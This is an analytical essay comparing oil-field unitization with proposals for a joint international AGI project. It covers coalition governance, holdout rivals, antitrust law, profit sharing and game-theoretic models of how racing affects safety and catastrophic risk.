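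Forethought argues that a coalition would restrain its leading member, because each country would fear losing its power to the others and would insist on checks before joining. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. If a project depends on what most of those leaders want, one bad leader is less dangerous.

A calculation shows how strong this reply could be. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 10 percent chance of electing a leader who would use AI to seize power. If one country controls the project, the risk is 10 percent. If five of the nine leaders would have to agree to a seizure of power, and the chances are independent, the risk falls to about 0.09 percent.

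The real risk would be higher, because the chances aren't independent. A war or a severe economic crisis could bring authoritarian leaders to power in several countries at once, and a powerful United States could pressure its allies. The calculation also assumes every founder has an equal vote. In Forethought's plan, the United States makes ordinary decisions alone, so the risk for those decisions would still be 10 percent. The coalition restrains the United States only where the founders' test applies, or where the allies can shut down the data centres or refuse to unlock the weights. The draft treaty includes none of these three checks.

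The strength of the reply also depends on the alternative. A project run by the United States alone would concentrate power just as much and give other countries no formal say, so even a weak coalition would probably be safer. It is harder to say whether a coalition would be safer than several well-regulated private developers, because the developers would check one another without a treaty but would also race. Forethought tentatively prefers the international project, partly because a monopoly would leave more time to deal with dangerous systems. Someone who worries more about a dictatorship than about an accident could reasonably prefer the competing companies, at least until the treaty includes the founders' test.

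## Can the project work if some rivals stay outside?

Even a well-designed project is in trouble if an important rival refuses to join. Oil companies on the Slaughter field in West Texas tried to put all 71,000 acres into one unit and failed. They ended up with 28 separate units, ranging from 80 to 4,380 acres.

Oil doesn't stop at a unit's boundary, so each group of owners risked losing some to its neighbours. To prevent this, the companies drilled 427 water-injection wells along the boundaries, where the water creates a ridge of high pressure that oil can't easily cross. The field didn't need any of these wells for production. Libecap and Wiggins, who counted them on company maps, put the cost at about $360,000 a well and $156 million in total, or roughly $2,200 for every acre of the field. (427 wells at exactly $360,000 would cost $153.7 million, so they probably rounded the cost per well.)

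Like Slaughter, many Texas fields had several units. Of 21 that *Oil and Gas Journal* covered in feature articles between 1950 and 1970, at least 16 did. The journal probably covered large and difficult fields more often, so the proportion among all Texas fields may have been lower.

### Why the race moves to the edge

Suppose companies A, B and C hold equal leases over one reservoir. A and B form a unit, and C stays outside. Each side captures oil in proportion to its number of wells. In this invented example, a well costs $1 million and a barrel sells for $10.

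| | Wells (unit / C) | Oil recovered | Unit earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 4 / 2 | 15 million barrels | $96 million | $48 million |
| Only C races | 4 / 8 | 12 million barrels | $36 million | $72 million |
| Both race | 16 / 8 | 9 million barrels | $44 million | $22 million |

C gains $24 million by racing while the unit goes slowly. The unit then does better by racing too, earning $44 million instead of $36 million. A and B have stopped racing each other, but their operator now has to race C.

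Most oil-producing states let a majority of owners bind the holdouts, but in Texas a unit binds only the owners who sign, under the Texas Natural Resources Code's *Cooperative Development* (1977). The state's regulator must also check that the unit protects the rights of owners who stay out, and that it offered every owner in the area the chance to join "on the same yardstick basis".

### What crosses the edge of an AI project

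Unlike an oil field, an AI project has no boundary on a map, but it can still lose researchers and customers to rivals, and spies can steal its weights. Outsiders can also train their own models on a better model's answers. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together in April 2026 to stop Chinese developers from copying their models.

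Better security and limits on chip sales would serve the same purpose as Slaughter's boundary wells. They would cost money without improving the project's models, and the members would need more of them the closer the outsiders were.

Outsiders also limit how much the project can slow down:

time until an outsider catches up = lead ÷ (1 − project's speed ÷ outsider's speed)

With a six-month lead, the project could work at half an outside rival's speed for a year, or stop for six months. After that it would have to return to full speed or let the rival take the lead.

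The outsiders closest in capability would probably be Chinese developers and companies that build on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They seem to be months rather than years behind the American leaders. The gap is hard to measure more precisely because developers keep their best models unreleased for a while, and a model trained on a rival's answers can score well on tests without being as capable. A treaty could stop new training runs, but it couldn't recall open-weight models that people around the world had already downloaded.

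### Three possible memberships

| Members | Who could still compete | How far behind they would probably be |
|---|---|---|
| US developers only | Chinese developers, developers in allied countries, users of open-weight models | Months |
| A coalition of democracies | Chinese developers, users of open-weight models | Months at first, longer if limits on chips work |
| A coalition that includes China | Smaller developers, users of open-weight models | Longer, unless a member leaves and takes the technology with it |

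A project limited to US developers would be the easiest to set up, because Congress could force holdouts to join, as many states do with the owners of a shared oil field. Congress might need to use that power, since Meta's Mark Zuckerberg responded to the September call for a slowdown without endorsing it, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. But Congress can't bind a Chinese developer, and the US allies that make essential chipmaking equipment would have no stake in the project and less reason to help contain the project's rivals.

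A coalition of democracies would have more control over chips. Forethought wants members to get the most advanced ones first, and perhaps to sell them only to the project. It also wants countries outside the project to promise not to supply states that break the project's rules, potentially including China and Russia. These measures could lengthen the project's lead, but China would see them as an attempt to keep it permanently behind. Forethought concedes that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

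Including China would remove the strongest outsider, and Forethought's draft treaty invites it to join, though not as a founder. The plan leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely. But the voting rules give China little reason to accept. Even if China bought all the equity open to later members, the founders could use their 67 percent to change the treaty over China's objections.

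China could ask for a veto over changes to the treaty and over the release of the most capable models. The United States would be reluctant to agree, and a veto would make deadlock more likely. More members would also make it harder to keep the weights secure. If China later left, its researchers would still know the project's methods, so it might be a closer rival than if it had never joined.

### Would outsiders accept the terms?

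Forethought offers a deal to countries that stay out. To be "in good standing", a country must not attack the members, with cyber weapons or otherwise, and must not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's permission. In return it gets:

- paid access to models that the project chooses to open up
- the right to trade in products developed with AI
- a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty
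- a "fair share" of resources that AI makes newly valuable
- part of the 10 percent of equity reserved for such countries

Any country that breaks the rules loses all of this, and the members cut it out of AI-related trade.

A violation would be fairly hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 290,000 of them for 100 days. With 29,000 chips, the run would take almost three years.

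The limit would also keep outsiders well behind, at least initially. Suppose the project trains its models with 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times the limit. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, an outsider with the same methods could match the project's model within the limit after about 3.3 years, or about 1.7 years if the halving takes six months. The project would have to keep lowering the limit to preserve its lead, so outsiders would be agreeing to a rule that got stricter over time.

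Small countries would probably accept, since they have almost no chance of building the leading model anyway. China's position is different. It has about 19 percent of the population outside the founding countries, so if every other country also complied, it would get about 1 percent of the equity. It would do better to race if:

chance of winning × annual prize > annual value of complying

Suppose the winner earns $1 trillion a year. China's equity would bring in $10 billion. If access and trade were worth another $40 billion, China would expect to earn more by racing if it thought it had more than a 5 percent chance of winning. This ignores the cost of racing, which would be very high, and the military value of winning, which might be even higher. A country only months behind would surely put its chances above 5 percent.

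China would also have to trust the project to keep its side of the deal. The members decide by a two-thirds vote whether a country is in good standing, and under some readings of the draft treaty the United States would have enough votes to decide alone. Only members are promised the right to buy frontier chips. After a few years of compliance, an outsider would have fewer advanced chips and less experience with large training runs than if it had raced, so it would be in a poor position to object if the members cut its benefits.

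The terms would therefore work best on countries that have little effect on the race. To keep a close rival in, the project would have to offer it a much larger share and a vote that the founders couldn't override. Letting the rival keep enough chips to resume its own work if the project broke its promises would also help, but it would shorten the project's lead.

### Joint production and joint selling

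Antitrust law may prevent even American developers that want to combine from doing so. When rivals merge, customers can no longer choose between them, and the merged company has less reason to lower prices or improve its products. A similar concern applies when companies stay separate but agree on prices or output. Courts are more lenient towards a restriction that a useful joint venture needs in order to work, which lawyers call an ancillary restraint.

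The owners in an oil unit must produce jointly to preserve the reservoir's pressure, but they can sell their oil separately. The Texas Natural Resources Code exempts approved units from the state's antitrust law but bars them from refining or marketing their oil together. They also can't limit the field's output, which only the regulator may do.

The US government tested the same distinction in a court case over the Cotton Valley field in Louisiana. More than 30 people and companies had rights to the field's oil and gas, which came up under high pressure. A 1939 experiment showed that they could extract the liquids and pump the remaining gas back down. They formed a unit the following year, and by 1947 its members produced more than 90 percent of the field's output.

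That June the government sued some 15 companies and 18 individuals under the Sherman Act. In its complaint, quoted at length in *United States v. Cotton Valley Operators Committee* (Dawkins, 1948), the government accepted that single owners couldn't afford to reinject the gas. Its charges concerned activity above ground, where it accused the members of processing the output together beyond what reinjection required, shutting out other companies, and selling the products at uniform prices.

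No court decided whether this was illegal. The defendants wanted to see government documents, including FBI reports, and the judge ordered the government to produce them so that he could decide which were privileged. The government refused, and the judge dismissed the case (Dawkins, 1949, *United States v. Cotton Valley Operators Committee*). An equally divided U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *U.S. v. Cotton Valley Operators Committee* (1950). Justice Tom Clark, who had been attorney general when the government sued, took no part.

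The case is weak evidence about the law, but it shows that the government considered joint selling the legally vulnerable part of a unit. Oil companies that sell separately avoid this risk.

A joint AI project would be harder to defend than Cotton Valley. One oil field competes with thousands of others, so even a unit that covers a whole field has little power over the price of oil. Forethought wants its project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI. Restricting rival development is the purpose of that project, so its members could hardly call the restriction a minor side effect of working together.

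### American AI developers in late 2026

Developers have asked for permission to do much less than merge, and officials have been unenthusiastic. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) described the request more broadly, as a waiver that would let rivals discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

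Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller companies share his concern that the leaders would use an exemption to strengthen their position. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". A joint project would give companies like his even more reason to object, because it would also combine their largest competitors.

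The Justice Department has been a little more welcoming. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to the department's business-review process, in which companies describe a plan and officials say whether they would challenge it. A favourable answer wouldn't stop private lawsuits like the one consumers have already filed over the slowdown.

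Existing rules cover only part of what a joint project would do. A 2014 policy statement allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may coordinate on capabilities or release dates. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives research ventures protection that Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls only partial. More general guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but the government withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by the summer of 2026, according to AI Central's blog post *The “Safety” Cartel*.

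Antitrust lawyers disagree about whether the slowdown itself would be legal. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether a deal reduces output, whatever its stated purpose. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the antitrust division, argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so the law should protect such agreements as ancillary restraints. His argument could also cover a joint project, but a court would have to accept that the catastrophe was likely and that less restrictive cooperation wouldn't prevent it.

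No exemption for a slowdown or a joint project appears to have passed. The narrow information-sharing bill from Senators Banks and Schiff was included in the annual defence bill, according to a source quoted by Bloomberg and relayed by Asianet Newsable.

### Would sharing access help?

Members of a joint project could copy the oil companies and divide the product instead of the revenue. Each would get access to the same model and sell its own services at its own prices. This would avoid the charge of joint selling, as long as the project didn't control prices indirectly.

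Suppose the project spends $2 to run a task, charges members $10, and divides the profit by equity. A member with a 20 percent share gets back $1.60 of the $8 profit on each task it buys, so its net cost is at least $8.40 per task. No member could sell for less without losing money, and customers would pay almost as much as if the members had agreed on a price. The project should instead charge members what it costs to run the model and bill them separately for training, in proportion to their shares. This is close to how oil owners pay for wells and collect their barrels.

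Limiting access to members would raise a different objection, that the project illegally shuts out other companies. Through a consortium called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. According to an April analysis cited by AI Central, even this could breach the Sherman Act. At Cotton Valley, the government likewise complained that the members had shut out other processors and sellers. A joint project could reduce this risk by selling access to non-members on similar terms, but that would remove one of the main rewards for joining.

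Paying members in cash would avoid conflict between those that can make very different use of the same model, but the project would then have to sell the model's services on behalf of all members. Whether members received cash or use of the model, the developers would no longer compete to build the best model, and they would probably need an act of Congress to make that legal.

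## Would shared profits make the AI operator more careful?

If Congress let the leading developers stop competing, it would probably expect them to be more careful in return. Shared profits make oil companies more careful with a reservoir because nearly all the damage from racing falls on the companies with leases there.

An AI accident could ruin the companies that caused it, but most of the people it harmed would own no part of the project. Pooling can't make owners bear harm that falls on other people. Oil spills also harm outsiders, as Deepwater Horizon did in 2010, but unitization doesn't address that harm, which governments handle through safety rules and liability.

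### What a delay is worth to the owners

To see how far pooling profits would help, suppose four developers are racing and a disaster would cost each of them $500 billion. A delay for more safety work would cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth $5 billion to each. But a developer that delayed alone would lose $200 billion, mostly because its customers would switch to the other three.

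If the four companies formed a pool, a delay would cost them only $50 billion in total, because most of the income would arrive later instead of going to a rival. The delay would save them $20 billion in expected losses, so it still wouldn't be worth the cost. If the members were instead governments that also counted harm to their citizens, and a disaster would do $20 trillion of such harm, the same delay would save another $200 billion, more than it costs.

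| Who decides | Cost of delay | Expected losses avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer alone | $200 billion | $5 billion | −$195 billion |
| Four developers in a pool | $50 billion | $20 billion | −$30 billion |
| A pool whose governments also count harm to citizens | $50 billion | $220 billion | +$170 billion |

A lone developer would delay only if delaying cut the chance of disaster by at least 40 percentage points. The profit-sharing pool would delay for a cut of 2.5 points, and the governments would delay for less than a quarter of a point. The pool would therefore take many precautions that racing developers skip, but it would still skip some that the public would want.

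The governments would only have to count 15 percent of the harm to their citizens for delay to be worthwhile. But the nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have less than a tenth of the world's population, and a disaster could easily reach everyone else.

### Fewer teams and less hostility

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

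A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0, it doesn't mind who wins. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, and the result is:

chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

The chance of disaster is zero if μ, the importance of capability in deciding the race, is at least e × n, the level of hostility times the number of teams. A team that cuts safety a little improves its odds of winning, and winning matters more to it when hostility is high. The extra danger matters to the team only if it wins, and with many rivals it probably won't. So more teams and more hostility both lead to less safety. A high μ leads to more safety, because capability then decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

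The formulas for the three information cases give these risks when μ = 1:

| Teams | Hostility | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They found that extra teams can lower the risk in only one case. This happens when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that didn't need to cut corners.

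Profit sharing works by reducing hostility (e). If two companies each gave the other a third of their shares, the winner would keep two thirds of the prize and the loser would get one third. If they cared only about money, this would lower e from 1 to 0.5, because the loser would get half as much as the winner. Exchanging half their shares would lower e to zero.

However, talks about a pool could make the race more dangerous if they failed, because developers would have to reveal how capable they are in order to value one another's methods. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, the risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both.

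Two assumptions make merging look better in this model than it would be in practice. First, a single team has nobody to beat and loses nothing by being safe, so it would always choose complete safety. A real project would lose income by waiting. Second, a team values a disaster at zero whether it bankrupts the company or kills millions of people, so the model leaves out harm to outsiders.

A little experimental evidence suggests that competition affects safety choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those ahead. Partners in a pool can't fall behind one another, but the pool could still fall behind an outsider.

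### Sharing the prize without merging

Rival developers could also stay separate and agree that the loser gets part of the winner's prize. Tan (2025) studied this in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a model of two developers that each choose when to deploy AGI. A disaster costs both the same amount, whichever one causes it, so it cancels out when a developer compares going first with going second. The developer deploys as soon as first place is worth more than second, even if it expects to lose money overall. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region".

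Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, restates Tan's conditions with the loser's share of the prize written as S:

prize at which a developer deploys = I ÷ ((1 − 2S) × π)

prize at which deploying first breaks even = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ ((1 − S) × π)

Suppose the cost of deploying, I, is $100 billion; the chance that the AI is safe, π, is 90 percent; and the cost of a disaster to each developer, D, is $1 trillion.

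| Loser's share of the prize | Developers deploy at a prize of | Deploying first breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| None | $111 billion | $222 billion |
| 25 percent | $222 billion | $296 billion |
| 33.3 percent | $333 billion | $333 billion |

Without sharing, each developer would deploy even if the prize were only half what it needed to break even. If the loser gets a third of the prize, neither developer deploys at an expected loss. A bigger disaster requires a more equal split. If the disaster would cost each developer $10 trillion, the loser would have to get almost 48 percent.

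A split that solves the developers' problem can still expose the public to too much risk. If the $1 trillion disaster would also do $20 trillion of harm to everyone else, the prize would have to be worth about $2.6 trillion to justify the risk. Developers that shared the prize two to one would deploy for a prize of only $333 billion.

A windfall clause, under which the winner gives away part of its profits, has a similar effect if the losers value what the money pays for. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a pledge to the *Racing to the Precipice* model and finds that it can reduce the danger by sharing the risk of losing. But if a developer's rival would choose the causes, the developer might care almost as much about winning as it would without the clause.

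### How far would a profit-seeking project slow down?

The four-developer example assumes that delay reduces the risk only slightly. If AI development is very dangerous and delay makes it much safer, shared profits alone could slow a project considerably. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs developing AI from the point where it automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6 percent.

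Racing labs go faster partly to win the commercial prize and partly because each counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. Without the contest for the prize, the risk would be 12 percent. If the contest continued but each lab counted all of that danger, the risk would be 33 percent. Sharing all profits would deal with both causes. A partial merger would help less, since the risk is still 53 percent with two racing labs, compared with 81 percent with four.

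The joint payoff favours such a long delay because labs in this model discount future income by only 0.25 percent a month, or about 3 percent a year. They keep slowing down until another month would reduce the danger by less than that. Investors in AI companies usually want much higher returns. At a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the project would stop slowing down sooner, and Gan's figures imply a risk of catastrophe between 12 and 33 percent. The model also leaves out revenue from customers and harm beyond the labs' own losses. Even in the baseline, the owners would accept a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, which most people outside the project would surely want to reduce further.

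The 75 percent figure is one forecasting group's judgment about a particular scenario, so the results are illustrative. When Gan lowers it to 25 percent, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4 percent. Outside competition could matter more than either figure. If the three labs could delay by at most 12 months, the best common rule would leave a 47 percent risk in the baseline case. A project with a one-year lead over China might face roughly that limit.

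Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether two profit-seeking firms might slow down without a pool. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and the danger begins when AI capabilities get ahead of it. Each firm can see the other's progress and respond. When the danger is low, both race, and when it is high, both hold back because neither wants to lose its future profits. When the danger is moderate, either racing or holding back can sustain itself. A pool or a simple agreement could be especially useful in that case because it could move the firms from racing to holding back.

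This differs from Tan's conclusion that even an enormous disaster wouldn't deter developers. Tan assumes that a race is under way, so a developer that waits still faces the danger from its rival's deployment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's pause can lead the other to slow down too. They find that this mutual slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them. That is an argument for a pool, because its members could inspect the operator's best models.

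The same model gives a simple test for two firms that share all their profits. They would prefer keeping pace with safety research to racing forever if:

yearly hazard from racing > (1 − speed of safety research) × growth in profits when both race

If safety research moves at half the firms' maximum speed, and racing makes profits grow by 6 percent a year, the firms would hold back only if racing carried an annual risk of disaster above 3 percent. Over ten years, a 3 percent annual risk adds up to a 26 percent chance of disaster, which the firms would accept in return for faster growth. Outsiders would face the same danger without sharing in the profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more readily if they counted losses to society.

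### Making harm to outsiders count

A court could make the project pay for the harm it does. In Tan's model, enough liability stops developers from deploying at an expected loss. But in the four-developer example, delaying would make financial sense only if the companies expected to owe at least $3 trillion. The disaster itself would already have cost them $2 trillion, so they might have little left to pay with. Tan accepts that nobody could enforce liability after an existential disaster, but argues that it would still deter developers beforehand because they can't know how bad a failure would be. Even so, a company has little financial reason to fear a claim larger than it could pay.

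Governments are more promising owners than companies because they have more to lose. They would still disagree about how cautious to be, because a member's share of the profits may not match its share of the harm. Suppose the $50 billion delay cuts the chance of disaster by only 0.2 percentage points. A member with 2 percent of the equity and 15 percent of the citizens at risk would pay $1 billion and avoid about $6 billion in expected harm. The United States, with 52 percent of the equity and perhaps 45 percent of those citizens, would pay $26 billion to avoid about $20 billion, so it would vote against the delay.

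The equal-share rule from oil fields doesn't prevent this, because it covers only the costs that the partners pay through the unit. Giving outside countries some of the profits wouldn't solve the problem either, and might make them keener on an early release. They would need a say in safety decisions, or someone involved in those decisions who represented their interests.

Governments can also take harm to outsiders into account without owning an AI project. A regulator could require every developer to delay, so that no company would lose customers to a domestic rival by waiting. A joint project therefore has to offer some advantage over several well-regulated companies.

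### One project or several?

The main advantage of a single project is time. With no close rival, it could slow down when its models became dangerous, and Forethought thinks that even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. It could also shift effort from speed to safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms leads them to spend more of it on speed. It concludes that consolidation can improve welfare, but only in some circumstances.

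Combining projects also reduces the number of developers that could cause a disaster. If four developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of causing one, the chance that at least one did so would be about 19 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single project with the same safety standards. The gap would be smaller if the four developers used similar methods and would make the same mistake.

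Forethought's plan for an international project would start by speeding up. Its training runs would be 3 or 10 times larger than otherwise, which is meant to give it a big enough lead to slow down later. The plan's author, the philosopher William MacAskill, also expects the larger budget to attract companies. He thinks the project should start fairly soon, because the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and governments might struggle to fund one ten times that size.

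Kapelko warns that cooperation which speeds up development raises the expected damage, because it leaves less time for safety research. In that model, the chance of a safe deployment after t years of research is:

1 − e^(−λt)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and λ is the rate of research progress. If λ is 0.5 and researchers have four years, the chance of disaster is 13.5 percent. If bigger training runs shorten that time by six months, the chance rises to 17.4 percent, which adds $39 billion of expected damage for every $1 trillion that a disaster would cost. Kapelko would charge developers for the extra damage and spend the money on safety research. MacAskill's plan could still give researchers more time overall if the project later paused for longer than the time it had lost. Researchers would also have more advanced models to study during the pause. But the acceleration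 would happen first, and the members might then decide not to pause.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons why shared profits might not make the operator more careful. Leaders who had merged the developers to beat China would find it politically hard to slow down, even with a large lead. China might respond by merging its own developers and speeding up too, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the American project. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and less innovative than several companies, which could use up the lead it gained by combining their compute.

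Competition sometimes encourages safety as well. Companies look for faults in their rivals' models, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to offer safer products where customers can tell the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several companies that build competing products on it. The companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier can invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. If the companies shared their profits, they would have reason to cut their safety spending. However, the paper deals with harms such as toxic output, misinformation and misuse, and customers can't protect themselves from a global catastrophe by choosing a safer product.

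A single joint project could be more or less secure than several separate developers. It would have fewer systems to defend and could get more help from government security agencies. But its models would be a more valuable target, so it might face more serious attacks, and sooner. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than all the separate companies combined. Forethought, which says it isn't expert on this point, thinks the government could provide or require strong security for several companies.

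Forethought's 2024 note concludes, with great uncertainty, that a single Western project would probably be harmful on balance, mainly because it would concentrate power. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many other estimates, and says regulation would probably control much of the racing between Western companies. MacAskill's 2026 note, also from Forethought, tentatively favours an international project, but one run by a coalition whose members would restrain one another. The extra time gained by merging would be worth a great deal of bureaucracy and lost innovation if racing carried a risk close to Gan's 75 percent, but a merger would be much harder to justify if the risk were a few percent and regulators could reduce it further.

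The 2024 note also suggests a project that does only the first stage of training and the safety testing. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This resembles an oil unit, in which the partners produce together and sell separately. The companies could still compete on the safety of their products, and the operator wouldn't have to race them to build the underlying model. But the operator would have to resist pressure from all the companies to release the next model sooner.
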